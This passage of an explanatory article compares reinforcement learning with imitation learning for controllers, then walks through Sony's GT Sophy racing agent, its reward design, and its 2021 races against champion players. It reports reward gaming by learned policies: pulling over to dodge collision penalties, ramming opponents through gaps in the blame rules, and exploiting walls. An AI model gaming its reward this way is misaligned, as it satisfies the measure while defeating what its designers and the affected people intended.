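# Reinforcement learning without labelled data, and whether learned controllers outperform humans

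## How a controller learns from rewards instead of labelled examples

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program to act by trial and error. After the program acts, it receives a numerical score for how the task is going, and the training procedure makes it more likely to repeat whatever led to good scores. Engineers use this method to train controllers, the programs that decide from moment to moment what a car, a drone or a robot arm does next.

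In supervised learning, the most common kind of machine learning, people collect examples and label each with the correct answer, such as whether a photograph contains a cat. For a controller, a label is the right action in a particular situation, such as how hard to brake at a given speed and distance from an obstacle. Somebody has to supply these labels, usually by doing the task while a computer records their actions. Reinforcement learning doesn't need labels, yet controllers trained with it have beaten expert humans at car racing in a simulator, at drone racing and at table tennis.

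It isn't obvious how a controller can learn from rewards, because a bad score shows that a run went badly but not what the right action would have been.

### A car and a stalled van

A controller driving a car towards a van stalled in its lane might receive the state ten times a second. The state consists of the facts that matter for what happens next, such as the car's speed, its distance from the van and its position across the road. The controller then outputs an action, which is some amount of braking and steering. The rule that turns states into actions is called the policy. In modern work it is usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, written $\theta$. The policy may be partly random, in which case $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that it picks action $a$ in state $s$.

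Getting past the van is a simple example of motion planning, which means choosing how a body moves to a goal without hitting anything or exceeding its physical limits. A conventional motion planner uses a map and a model of the vehicle to search for a whole path. A learned policy produces the path one action at a time, without searching.

The last element is the reward, a number the controller receives after every step. Suppose the car gets +1 for reaching the clear road beyond the van, −1 for hitting anything, and −0.01 for any step that does neither, so that delay slightly lowers its total reward.

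There are now two ways to train the policy. One is to record a good driver and copy. This is imitation learning, and its simplest form, behaviour cloning, treats the recordings as ordinary labelled data. Each recorded state $s_i$ carries a label $a_i^*$, the action that the driver took, and training looks for the $\theta$ that makes the policy's answers match:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(\pi_\theta(s_i),\, a_i^*\big)$$

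where $\ell$ measures the mismatch. The other way is reinforcement learning, which looks for the $\theta$ that collects the most reward:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_\tau\big[\, r_0 + \gamma\, r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots + \gamma^{T-1} r_{T-1} \,\big]$$

Here $\tau$ is one whole run, $T$ is its length in steps, $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over the runs this policy produces. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and ten steps a second, a reward counts for about 90% of its full value if it is one second away and about 37% if it is ten seconds away.

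The second formula no longer contains the label $a^*$. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning for robots, makes the same distinction between imitation, which fits demonstrated actions, and reinforcement learning, which optimises outcomes. The formulas also differ in where the states come from, and this matters a great deal. The imitation formula uses the states that the driver visited, while the reinforcement learning formula uses whatever states the policy itself gets into, including bad ones.

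### One update, step by step

The most direct way for a computer to optimize the second objective is the policy gradient method. The computer estimates which small change in $\theta$ would raise the expected reward, makes that change, and repeats the process.

In a simplified version of the car's problem, the car makes one decision, thirty metres from the van: brake or hold speed. It brakes with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, where $\theta$ is the policy's only adjustable number. Training starts at $\theta = 0$, so the car initially brakes at random, half the time.

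Suppose the policy drives twice. On the first run it happens to hold its speed and hits the van ten steps later, for a total reward of −0.10 − 1 = −1.1 (ignoring the discount for simplicity). On the second it happens to brake, then takes twenty steps to get round the van and reach clear road, for a total of −0.20 + 1 = +0.8.

Next, for each run, the method computes the derivative, with respect to $\theta$, of the logarithm of the probability of the action just taken. The sign of this derivative gives the direction to move $\theta$ to make that action more likely. The derivative is $1 - p = 0.5$ for braking and $-p = -0.5$ for holding speed.

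The learning algorithm then multiplies each of these by the total reward of its run. Braking gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. Holding speed gives −0.5 × −1.1 = 0.55, which is positive because making a crash less likely means making braking more likely. The average is 0.475, so with a step size of 1, $\theta$ moves from 0 to 0.475, and the chance of braking rises from 50% to about 62%.

Nobody told the car to brake. If a driving instructor had been sitting alongside and had labelled the moment "brake", behaviour cloning (with the usual logarithmic measure of mismatch) would have moved $\theta$ by the derivative for braking, 0.5, and ended up in almost the same place. The near-tie comes from the numbers chosen here, but the resemblance between the two updates is general. Written out for many steps, they are

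$$\text{imitation:} \quad \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_i^* \mid s_i)$$

$$\text{reinforcement:} \quad \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t^i \mid s_t^i)\; R(\tau^i)$$

where $R(\tau^i)$ is the total reward of run $i$. The label enters the imitation update as $a_i^*$, the action to make more likely. In the reinforcement update its place goes to $a_t^i$, an action that the policy tried, and the total reward decides whether to push that action's probability up or down and how hard.

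The update above requires neither the right action nor a model of the car, even though the expected reward depends on the probability of each possible run, which in turn depends on the physics of the tyres, the brakes and the slope of the road. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford textbook, explains why. The probability of a run is the product of the probability of the starting state, the policy's probability of each action, and the physical probability of each next state. A standard identity, $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$, turns the gradient of the expected reward into an average that one can estimate by driving and recording. The logarithm turns the product into a sum in which only the policy's terms depend on $\theta$, so differentiating removes the other terms and leaves the update above. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of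 the field, gives the same derivation under the name "likelihood ratio estimator". The oldest algorithm built on it, REINFORCE, dates from 1992.

A label identifies the right action among all the possible ones, whereas a reward grades only the action the policy tried. The policy therefore has to keep trying different actions, because if its chance of braking were zero, it would never find out what braking does. It also has to try them often, because the total reward for a run scales the update for every action in it. If the car brakes perfectly and then clips the kerb four seconds later, the update makes the perfect braking less likely too. These errors average out over thousands of runs, since good braking precedes good outcomes more often than bad ones, but any single update is very noisy.

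Much of the field's effort has gone into reducing that noise. One method weights each action only by the rewards that came after it, since braking now can't affect earlier rewards. Another trains a second network, the critic, to predict how much reward usually follows from each state, and weights actions by how far they beat that prediction. Gammelli and colleagues describe both methods, neither of which needs labelled examples. Both also work with more than two actions. To choose a steering angle, for example, the policy can output a bell curve over angles and sample from it.

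### What is wrong with copying a good driver

Given that noise, copying demonstrations is often an attractive alternative. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) point out in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that in many domains, demonstrating the desired behaviour is simple but writing a reward that produces it is hard. Imitation also needs no exploration, which tends to make training more stable and reduce the amount of data required. It is a popular method in robotics today, perhaps the most popular, so an argument against it has to identify specific weaknesses.

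Demonstrations are hard to collect because a skilled person has to drive, fly or steer the robot for as long as the training needs. A careful demonstrator also seldom produces the rare situations, which matter most. Gammelli and colleagues note that a human's body and a robot's may differ so much that the robot cannot execute the demonstrated action.

The demonstrator's skill also limits behaviour cloning. A policy gets the best possible score by doing exactly what the demonstrator did, including mistakes such as braking late. Foster and colleagues measure success in imitation by how far the policy falls short of the demonstrator, whom they explicitly do not assume to be optimal. Nothing in the objective rewards doing better, so there is little reason to expect a policy trained to imitate a champion to beat the champion. The limit is not strict, though, because a policy trained on many drivers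 might average out their individual mistakes. A variant called inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from the demonstrations and then optimises it, could also in principle outperform the demonstrators.

The remaining objection is less intuitive and has a good deal of mathematics behind it.

### Compounding error

Suppose the recorded driver always starts braking sixty metres from the van, so the recordings never show the car twenty metres away at full speed. The copied policy is nearly perfect, but a small error once makes it brake late. The car is now in a state that no recording covers, so the policy's next action is close to a guess, and a bad guess takes the car even further from the recorded states.

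Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how bad this can get, and Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the result compactly. Let the task last $T$ steps, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. Let $\epsilon$ be the chance that the copied policy $\pi$ picks a different action from the demonstrator $\pi^*$, averaged over the states that the demonstrator visits. Then the total costs $J$ satisfy

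$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

For ten seconds of driving, with $T = 100$ and an error rate of one in a thousand, the expected extra cost would be 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 if errors did not compound. The bound allows 100² × 0.001 = 10, a hundred times as much.

The square may look like an artefact of a loose proof, but it isn't one. Put all the policy's errors at the very first step: a one-in-ten chance of going wrong there, and perfection afterwards in every state that the demonstrator would visit, averages out to 0.001 per step. If a policy that goes wrong never finds its way back, it pays the full cost of 1 for all hundred steps. A tenth of 100 is 10. (Spread the errors evenly over the run instead, again with no recovery, and the extra cost is about 5. Still dreadful.)

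The remedy that Ross and colleagues propose is to train on the states that the learner reaches itself. Their algorithm, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), lets the half-trained policy drive, asks the expert what the right action would have been in each state it got into, adds those answers to the data and retrains. If the policy then errs at rate $\epsilon$ on its own states, the bound becomes

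$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon$$

where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost, supposing the expert takes over straight afterwards. With the same numbers that is 0.1 times $u$. Where mistakes are easy to recover from, $u$ is a small constant and the saving is enormous. Where a single wrong action ruins everything, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound is back at 10. A car one length from the van at full speed is in that position. It's also worth remembering that the two $\epsilon$'s are error rates on different sets of states, and one in a thousand may be a good deal harder to achieve on the messy set.

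Ross and colleagues tried this in Super Tux Kart, a kart-racing video game, on a floating track that the kart can fall off. They trained a steering policy on a human player's laps. Adding more laps did not reduce falls, because the laps were nearly all alike and none contained a recovery. DAgger collected one lap of about 1,000 labelled frames per round, and after 15 rounds the kart no longer fell off. In Super Mario Bros., a policy copied from a planning program kept getting stuck against obstacles, because the program always jumped well before reaching them and had never been stuck.

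DAgger fixes this with more labels, though. The expert has to be available throughout training to say what to do in situations that a competent person would never have got into. Reinforcement learning with fresh trials gets the same benefit without an expert, because the policy always trains on states it has reached itself and the reward scores its actions there.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proved that, without further assumptions, the performance gap between learner and expert grows in the worst case with the square of the task's length, even if the algorithm can query the expert as it goes. Foster and colleagues then showed that plain behaviour cloning with a logarithmic loss achieves a gap that grows only in proportion to the task's length if the demonstrator is deterministic and one policy serves for every time step, as with an ordinary neural network.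 Querying the expert cannot improve on that in general, so it is neither always necessary nor always sufficient for avoiding quadratic growth. Foster and colleagues also found that quadratic growth can return when the demonstrator doesn't act the same way every time, which is presumably true of every human.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) reached a harsher result for robots in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, which covers actions that vary smoothly, such as steering angles. For these actions, the earlier bounds assume a kind of exact match that no learner can achieve. They constructed stable systems, meaning that disturbances die away on their own, with a smooth and predictable expert. Even in these systems, any smooth deterministic imitator makes errors that grow exponentially with the length of the task. If the system may be unstable, no method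 that learns only from recordings avoids this exponential growth. In a simulation of one of their hard cases, random noise or no input at all performed worse than the learned policies at first but better by the end.

*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) takes that result as decisive evidence that changing the learning procedure will not help, and looks for other remedies. Simchowitz and colleagues themselves found that more complex policies can avoid the problem, for instance by committing to several actions at a time, and that recordings covering a wide enough range of states remove most of it. Committing to longer runs of actions leaves fewer decisions at which errors can compound. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes this rationale as common among robotics researchers and sets out to test it.

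These are worst cases, which often don't occur in practice. When Foster and colleagues cloned a controller for a simulated two-legged walker, a task with continuous actions, the imitator's shortfall did not grow with the length of the walk. Compounding error seems to be a real danger whose size depends heavily on the task.

Simchowitz and colleagues' lower bound also covers offline reinforcement learning, which optimises a reward using only existing recordings. Having a reward instead of labels is therefore not enough to avoid the bound. The policy also has to interact with its environment, so that it is scored in the situations its own mistakes lead to.

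### A robot arm in a narrow gap

*Harnessing Reinforcement Learning for Neural Motion Planning* (Jurgenson and Tamar, 2019) compares learning from rewards with learning from labelled examples on a motion-planning problem. The experiment is old by the field's standards and the algorithms have since changed, but it shows the mechanism unusually clearly.

They simulated a robot arm with four joints, moving in a vertical plane among box-shaped obstacles. A neural network received the arm's current joint angles and a goal, and output the next small movement. The rewards were the ones borrowed above for the car (+1 for reaching the goal, −1 for a collision and −0.01 for a step through free space), plus a small penalty for pushing a joint past its limit. A conventional planner supplied the demonstrations for the imitation learners.

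In the simple scene, with one obstacle, behaviour cloning succeeded on about 73% of new problems after 10,000 demonstrations and about 78% after 160,000. A reduced version of DAgger reached 80%. The full version would have needed a new plan for each of the hundreds of states in every training run, so Jurgenson and Tamar ran the planner for only the last five states of each failed attempt.

Their explanation is the same as for the kart track. The planner never hits anything, so its demonstrations contain no information about collisions, and few of them run close to the obstacles' edges. The reinforcement learner crashed often during training, which supplied the missing data. In a plot of the arm tip's positions during training, its points clustered near the obstacle boundaries, unlike the planner's.

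That explanation is plausible, but the results don't clearly support it. DDPG, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm of the time, succeeded on 82.5% of problems in the simple scene, barely ahead of DAgger. DDPG is related to the policy gradient. It trains a critic, then adjusts the policy's actions in the direction the critic scores higher. The modified version, DDPG-MP, reached 99.4%, but it also uses a model of how the arm moves and what the reward will be, both of which the programmer already knows in this problem. So some of the gap between 80% and 99.4% comes from better coverage of the edges, and probably more comes from knowing the model.

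The hardest scene had three obstacles, two of which formed a narrow passage. Plain DDPG succeeded 32% of the time, while DDPG-MP succeeded 82% of the time without demonstrations and 97% with them. Trial and error alone was difficult here because random movements almost never got the arm through the gap, and the arm learned from its collisions to avoid the gap altogether. Jurgenson and Tamar therefore supplied a planner's solution whenever an attempt failed. They scored each step of the solution with the reward and added it to the pool of experience, rather than using it as a label to match. These solutions were still demonstrations, and the best result depended on them.

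### What takes the place of labels

Training a controller without labels therefore still involves human input. People no longer specify what the controller should do in each situation, but they do other jobs that each shape the result.

The designers write the reward, and their choices can have unintended effects. Jurgenson and Tamar chose a step penalty of 0.01 by experiment, finding that it had to be small enough for moving freely to score better than colliding. With their discount factor of 0.99, an arm that wanders forever without touching anything loses a total of 0.01 / (1 − 0.99) = 1, which equals the penalty for a crash. If the step penalty were doubled, a policy that hadn't found the goal and would otherwise wander for more than about seventy steps would score better by driving straight into the nearest box. This is a simple example of a problem that Gammelli and colleagues warn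 about more generally, that optimisation can exploit a reward in ways its designers did not intend.

Developers build or buy a simulator, because trial and error with real vehicles would soon end in an expensive crash. In the Munich dissertation *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski (2024) explains that random exploration inherently conflicts with any guarantee of safety, so developers mostly train and evaluate such controllers in simulation, and that no simulation fully matches the world. Engineers call this mismatch the simulation-to-reality gap, and a controller that has to fly or drive for real must be able to handle it. The simulator supplies much of the knowledge that a demonstrator would otherwise provide, because its equations contain a great deal of what people know about how cars behave.

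The designers of a controller choose the situations in which its training runs start. If few runs start near a van, the controller will get little practice at avoiding one. Jurgenson and Tamar found that most randomly drawn problems were trivial, with the goal close by or nothing in the way, so they kept only problems in which the robot arm had to cross from one side of an obstacle to the other.

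Learning from rewards takes a very large number of trials. Jurgenson and Tamar allowed a four-jointed arm moving in a plane 64,000 runs in a simple scene and 160,000 in one with varied obstacles.

Learning from rewards can clearly take less human effort than recording demonstrations when a good simulator exists and success is easy to score, as in a race. This is much less certain for tasks like folding laundry. In either case, the controller is no longer trained to match a demonstrator's skill.

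### Superhuman, predictable, verifiable

Removing that target makes it possible for a controller to be superhuman, which here means better than the best humans tested, on a stated measure and under stated conditions. If the car stops two metres shorter than any of five professional drivers on a dry road, it is superhuman at stopping distance on dry roads, relative to those five. It may still perform very badly on wet roads. If the car reads its distance from the van directly from the simulator while the drivers have to judge it by eye, any claim that it is superhuman should include that difference.

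Besides performance, one might also want to know how predictable and how verifiable a controller is. Predictability is how well a person can say in advance what the policy will do. It comes in degrees and depends on the person. For example, someone who has watched a hundred runs may know that the car always passes the van on the left. Verifiability is whether one can prove a stated property, such as never colliding, for every situation that a model allows. A controller can have either without the other. One might prove that the car never hits the van without knowing which side it will pass on, or forecast its every move on an ordinary day without having a proof of anything.

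Reinforcement learning maximises average reward, which can hide a rare disaster, so the objective does not make a controller verifiable. In the car's reward, reaching clear road one step sooner adds about 0.01, and crashing instead of arriving subtracts 2. Training will therefore favour a manoeuvre that saves one step but causes a crash once in a thousand runs, because it gains about 0.01 and loses only 0.002 on average. Krasowski describes methods that put safety into the reward as achieving it "in expectation only", with no guarantee for states unlike those met in training.

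Learning from rewards does not prove that a controller is safe. A proof also requires a model of the system, including how other road users may move, and a precise definition of what counts as safe. Krasowski distinguishes two ways to use them. Offline verification checks the finished policy against every state in the model before the policy is put into use. For a car, this means checking every possible traffic situation, so Krasowski considers it infeasible for many such tasks. The check must also be repeated whenever the policy changes. Online verification determines which actions are safe from the current state at each step while the machine runs, and restricts the policy to those actions. Both guarantees depend on the model's assumptions, so a proof that assumes a van stays still does not cover the case where it rolls backwards.

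A report that a learned controller has beaten a human champion leaves most of the interesting questions unanswered. Readers still need to know what replaced the labels, including who wrote the reward, how faithful the simulator was, where the runs began and how many there were. They also need to know who the humans were, on what terms they competed, how the system failed when it did, and what anyone could have checked beforehand.

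## Gran Turismo Sophy: racing champions in a simulator

Gran Turismo is a series of PlayStation racing games known for realistic car physics. In 2021 Sony AI entered a learned controller, Gran Turismo Sophy (GT Sophy), in two team events against four of the world's best players. The humans won in July and GT Sophy won in October. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes the reward, the training set-up and the terms of the contest, so outsiders can examine the result closely.

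Before Gran Turismo Sophy, Fuchs, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Super-Human Performance in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy that beat the fastest of more than 50,000 human players over a solo lap. Racing against other cars is harder because it also involves passing, blocking and following rules about contact between cars.

### What the policy receives and controls

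Ten times a second, the game sends the policy a set of numbers rather than an image. Some describe the car, including its velocity, its acceleration, and the load and slip angle of each tyre. Others describe the road ahead as 60 points along each edge and 60 along the centre line, spaced to cover about the next six seconds of travel. Two further lists give the position, velocity and acceleration of nearby cars, one for those in front and one for those behind.

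The policy outputs two numbers between −1 and 1. One controls the steering, and the other controls the throttle when positive and the brake when negative. Unlike human players, the policy can't change gear or adjust the traction control.

Scientific American reported that each version of GT Sophy drove one type of car on one track. The three pairings were a fast road car at the Seaside circuit, a GT3-class race car at Maggiore, and a car capable of more than 300 km/h at Sarthe, the Le Mans circuit.

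### A critic that predicts a range of outcomes

GT Sophy's algorithm, quantile regression soft actor-critic (QR-SAC), uses a critic to estimate the reward that will follow each action. "Soft" refers to a small bonus for randomness in the policy's choices, which keeps it exploring.

An ordinary critic predicts one number, the average. Suppose that braking late into a corner brings 100 points nine times in ten, and −50 the tenth time, when the car spins. The average is 85. QR-SAC's critic outputs 32 numbers that span the possible totals from worst to best, and about three of them would sit near −50. Training moves the numbers $Z_i$ towards targets

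$$y_i = \sum_{k=0}^{6} \gamma^k r_{t+k} + \gamma^7\big[\, Z_i(s_{t+7}, a') - \alpha \log \pi(a' \mid s_{t+7}) \,\big]$$

The sum contains the seven rewards that the car collected over the next 0.7 seconds. The bracket contains the critic's prediction for everything after that and the bonus for randomness, whose weight $\alpha$ is 0.01. The action $a'$ is drawn from the current policy. The discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9896, so a reward about 6.6 seconds away counts half as much as an immediate one.

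Wurman and colleagues found that without the 32 numbers, GT Sophy would not have beaten the best human lap at Maggiore. The policy's update uses the average of those numbers, so training with this critic does not specifically teach the policy to avoid rare disasters. Late braking in the example still counts as 85, so it ranks above a perfectly safe line worth 80.

### Forty-five thousand hours of practice

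The game runs only in real time, so Sony AI sped up training by using more PlayStations and running up to 20 cars on each. With ten consoles, a solo-lap policy became faster than 95% of the players in a reference dataset within a day or two. It then trained for at least nine more days to get a few tenths of a second faster, accumulating more than 45,000 hours of driving. Training policies to race in traffic took 21 consoles and 7 to 12 days.

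Many game-playing programs improve through self-play, in which they compete against copies of themselves, but self-play alone worked badly for GT Sophy. Its copies never braked early, so a policy that had raced only copies was unprepared for people who did. A weak move in chess can only help the other player, but a driver who brakes a fraction of a second early may be hit from behind, and the car behind then takes the penalty. The team therefore added earlier policies and the game's own, slower computer drivers to the training opponents.

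Some skills also come up too rarely to learn by chance. To make a slingshot pass, a car follows closely in the low-drag air behind another car on a long straight and then pulls out. This might happen a few times in a race or not at all. A retired Gran Turismo driver helped the team pick out such situations, and many training runs started in them, with opponents programmed to keep to the left or the right. If a policy lost control during a test, the team saved the moment just before and started new runs from there. Sony AI's *How to Train Your Race Car* (2022) adds that skills tended to fade when the random sample of stored experience contained too little of them. The team fixed this by storing each kind of situation in its own table and drawing a fixed share of each sample from every table.

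### The reward, term by term

The reward is a weighted sum, and people tuned the weights by hand for each track.

The main term in the reward is progress along the track. If $l$ and $l'$ are the car's distances along the centre line, in metres, before and after a step, the policy receives $l' - l$ for that step, or about 5.6 at 200 km/h. A policy could increase this by cutting corners, so it earns no progress reward while the car is off the course. It also receives an off-course penalty that grows with the time spent outside the limits and with the square of the speed. Speeds at Sarthe are so high that squaring them made the penalties extremely large, so the team used unsquared speed there and doubled the penalty at the difficult first and last chicanes.

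The wall penalty has the same form but uses time in contact with a wall instead of time off the course. *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo* (Vasco, Seno and colleagues, 2024) explains that its own wall penalty stops the policy from using walls to change direction quickly. Collisions in a simulator injure nobody, so without a penalty a policy could bounce off barriers to get round corners. Training at Seaside and Maggiore also included a small penalty for sliding tyres, to help the policy learn to control the car.

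With these terms, the policy learned to drive fast but not to race. Behind a quick opponent, it followed and collected progress reward without risking a crash. The team added a passing term equal to the number of metres gained on each car between 20 metres behind and 40 metres ahead. The term subtracts the same amount for each metre lost, so the policy can't keep earning reward by repeatedly passing a car and dropping back.

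The weights determine how the agent trades these things off against each other. *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo* (Lee, Seno and colleagues, 2025) lists the weights for a closely related reward. A metre of progress adds 1 and a metre gained on a nearby car adds 3, while contact subtracts 6 plus half the square of the difference in speed. Assuming speeds are in metres per second, a brief bump at a difference of 2 subtracts 8 and closing three metres on a rival adds 9, so these terms alone would favour a bump that gained three metres.

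### Too timid, then too rough

Racing's rules about collisions are vague. Human stewards assign blame based on context, including how the contact affected the other car's race. For each collision, the game gave GT Sophy only a signal that contact had occurred.

Sony AI's *Don't Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022) describes several attempts to build sportsmanship into the reward. The first penalised every collision, whoever caused it. In tests against skilled drivers at Polyphony Digital, the studio that makes the game, the policy braked when other cars came near and gave way to them. To show the effect more clearly, the team trained a policy with very large collision penalties. It pulled over to the side of the road, waited for the other cars to pass, and then drove round alone. This is an example of reward misspecification, in which a policy satisfies the reward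 as written but defeats its purpose, which here was clean racing.

The team then tried to penalise only the collisions that GT Sophy caused. They had too few human-labelled collisions to train a classifier to identify the car at fault, so they talked to stewards and wrote rules for blame by hand. Training kept producing policies that hit other cars in ways the rules didn't cover. About a week before the July event, the latest policies were ramming opponents out of the way, and Polyphony's drivers warned that GT Sophy would be disqualified for this.

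The version that raced in July combined a small penalty for any contact with larger ones for the worst kinds. The rear-end penalty was the square of the difference in velocity, so hitting the car ahead 10 m/s too fast drew a penalty 25 times as large as hitting it 2 m/s too fast. At Sarthe, GT Sophy also received a fixed penalty for rear-ending or sideswiping a car on a straight, and for colliding in a curve unless the other car had hit it from behind. The penalty for any contact closed the loopholes, and the larger penalties allowed it to stay small.

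A blanket penalty had made the first policies timid. Sony AI attributes its later success to better driving skill around other cars and better practice opponents. With the reward held fixed, policies trained only against the game's own drivers caused many collisions, while policies trained against aggressive opponents kept away from other cars and lost. The same penalty can therefore produce bold or timid driving, depending on the opponents used in training.

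Instead of labelling data, people designed the reward, deciding what counted as an unfair collision and how heavily to penalise it. They also chose the practice situations, the opponents and the final policy. Training continued to produce slightly different policies after performance had stopped improving, so the team saved thousands of versions and first filtered them by measures such as lap times and collisions. A committee then compared the remaining candidates using skill tests, videos and trial races, and asked test drivers for their opinions.

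More recently, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) tried to automate part of the reward design in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*. A language model wrote candidate reward functions from a deliberately vague description of the task. A second model compared data and videos of the resulting drivers in pairs and picked the better one each time. One of the researchers then commented on the winner, and the cycle repeated. Because training takes a lot of compute, the system first discards candidates that disagree with earlier choices. A reward function that matches those choices on $P$ of $n$ pairs scores $(2P - n)/n$, which gives 0.6 for 80 pairs out of 100 and 0 for guessing. On one track with one car, the resulting policies were competitive with GT Sophy. This method does use labels, but they record which of two drives is better, and a model supplies them.

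*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) studies the same score as a way to tune and learn rewards. Its Gran Turismo reward is still a weighted sum of features, mostly those Wurman and colleagues described.

### July and October 2021

The July event began with solo laps. Three top players each tried to beat GT Sophy's time on one track, with a "ghost" of its car to follow, but none succeeded.

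| Track | Human driver | Human's best (s) | GT Sophy (s) | Gap (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaside | Emily Jones | 107.964 | 106.417 | 1.547 |
| Maggiore | Valerio Gallo | 114.466 | 114.249 | 0.217 |
| Sarthe | Igor Fraga | 194.888 | 193.080 | 1.808 |

In the team races, four copies of GT Sophy competed against four leading players, all Japanese because the pandemic limited travel. Points ranged from 10 for first place to 1 for eighth, and the last race, at Sarthe, counted double. GT Sophy won the first two races and led 40 to 38. At Sarthe the humans finished first, second, fifth and seventh, and won the event 86 to 70.

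Sony AI's *The Race to Turn a World-class AI into a World Champion* (2022) traces the loss to three faults that lap times would not have revealed. The July version used one policy for driving alone and another for traffic. One car switched between them mid-turn, at a speed the traffic policy couldn't handle, and spun off. Other cars drove too slowly whenever an opponent was a safe distance ahead, because training had included few such cases and the policy relied too heavily on an input that indicated only that some car was within 75 metres. On the last lap, a GT Sophy car passed Tomoaki Yamanaka for second place, then braked as he came back past. Its practice opponents had never been fast enough to catch up from behind, so it had little experience of being overtaken.

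In the 111 days before the rematch, the team trained a single, deeper network for both kinds of driving, removed the misleading input, built faster opponents and wrote tests for each fault. GT Sophy won the October rematch 104–52, finishing first and second in all three races.

The start at Sarthe was difficult enough that the team used a special policy for the first 2,100 metres. The GT Sophy car that started at the front still collided with a human driver in the first chicane and fell to last, but it recovered to win. GT Sophy received two penalties for excessive contact in that race, and the humans received one penalty and two warnings.

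### How superhuman was it?

The solo laps are the strongest evidence that GT Sophy outperforms human drivers. At Seaside and Sarthe, each of its 100 laps was faster than the best lap of any human in the reference data, which covered about 12,000 players on one track and 9,000 on the other. At Maggiore, its average lap only matched the best human lap, Gallo's 114.181 seconds. Gallo had improved to that time after studying GT Sophy's line, and it was faster than the lap that had beaten him in July.

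The team result rests on much less evidence: three races on one day against four people, after an earlier loss to the same four. GT Sophy's tactics had known weaknesses. It overtook at the first opportunity on a straight, even when that left the other car enough room to use the slipstream and pass again. It also tried to pass drivers who were about to slow down to serve a penalty. Part of the reason may be that its training gave a reward seven seconds away less than half the weight of an immediate one, though Wurman and colleagues did not test this.

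GT Sophy and the human drivers also raced under different conditions. GT Sophy received the exact position and speed of every nearby car, including those behind it, and the load on each of its tyres, while the humans had a screen and mirrors. It responded in about 23 to 30 milliseconds, compared with the 200 to 250 milliseconds usually quoted for professional athletes. The humans had the advantage of seeing kerbs and whole cars, while GT Sophy received only lines for the track edges and points for the cars. They could also adjust their controls 60 times a second, compared with ten for GT Sophy.

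Wurman and colleagues tested whether reaction time mattered by retraining Sophy with delays of 100, 200 and 250 milliseconds. All three versions still set superhuman lap times at Maggiore. This mostly answers the question for solo laps, but the test didn't include racing against other cars, when quick reactions presumably matter more.

GT Sophy's larger advantage, and the harder one to remove, was that it raced in the same simulator it had trained in. It did not have to adapt from simulation to a real car, its inputs contained no sensor noise, and crashes in practice did no physical damage.

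### Driving by camera

Later versions used much less privileged information. In *Expert Human-Level Driving in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Imamura, Seno and colleagues (2021) had already trained a policy on images from the game screen. The policy reached expert level but remained about three seconds behind the best humans.

Vasco and colleagues closed that gap in 2024. Their policy receives a 64 by 64 pixel colour image of the view ahead and 17 numbers that a real car could measure on board, such as its speed and steering angle. During training, the critic still receives the exact shape of the track. The car can race without that information because only the policy drives once training is over. Sony's table tennis robot, Ace, uses the same arrangement.

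On three tracks, 500 solo laps by the policy were compared with the best time among more than 130,000 players. The policy beat that time in 94.0% of laps at Monza, 99.8% at Tokyo and 100% at Spa. During these laps, the game paused at every step until the policy had chosen its action. When the game ran in real time, the policy beat the best time in 69.3% of laps at Monza.

The policy was also brittle. At a different time of day, when the light and clouds changed, it could not complete a lap of Monza. With 2% noise in its speed and other on-board measurements it always finished, with 4% it finished a third of the time, and above 6% it could no longer drive. Vasco and colleagues did not train the policy for such changes, so these failures don't show that camera-based driving must be fragile. But a record lap in one set of conditions is little evidence that a policy can drive the same track at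 another time of day.

Lee and colleagues added other cars in 2025. Their policy has a memory to keep track of cars that have left the camera's view, and it couldn't overtake anyone without it. The policy started last in a field of 20 and raced the game's 19 computer drivers over four laps. Lee and colleagues compared its winning margin with those of GT Sophy, retrained for this task, and Mikail Hizal, a former world champion in the game. At Tokyo the camera-based policy did better than both, possibly because its camera images showed which way other cars were pointing. At Spa it matched GT Sophy and beat Hizal. At Sarthe it beat most of Hizal's results but spent more time in contact with other cars. Hizal drove three trials on each track, while each saved policy ran 500 races, and he never raced the policy directly.

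Other work addresses GT Sophy's restriction to one car. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC* (2025) trained a single policy on about 400 vehicles and tested it on about 100 others, including a racing kart. Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy™, Five Years On* (2026) reports that the version players can now race against in the commercial game drives well over 500 cars, though its purpose is to give players of all levels a good race. The same account describes adding a planner to a finished policy to adjust its behaviour, for instance to make it drive more conservatively. This requires as few as 100 laps of data, compared with 80,000 for the baseline method.

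## Racing drones against champion pilots, 2022 to 2026

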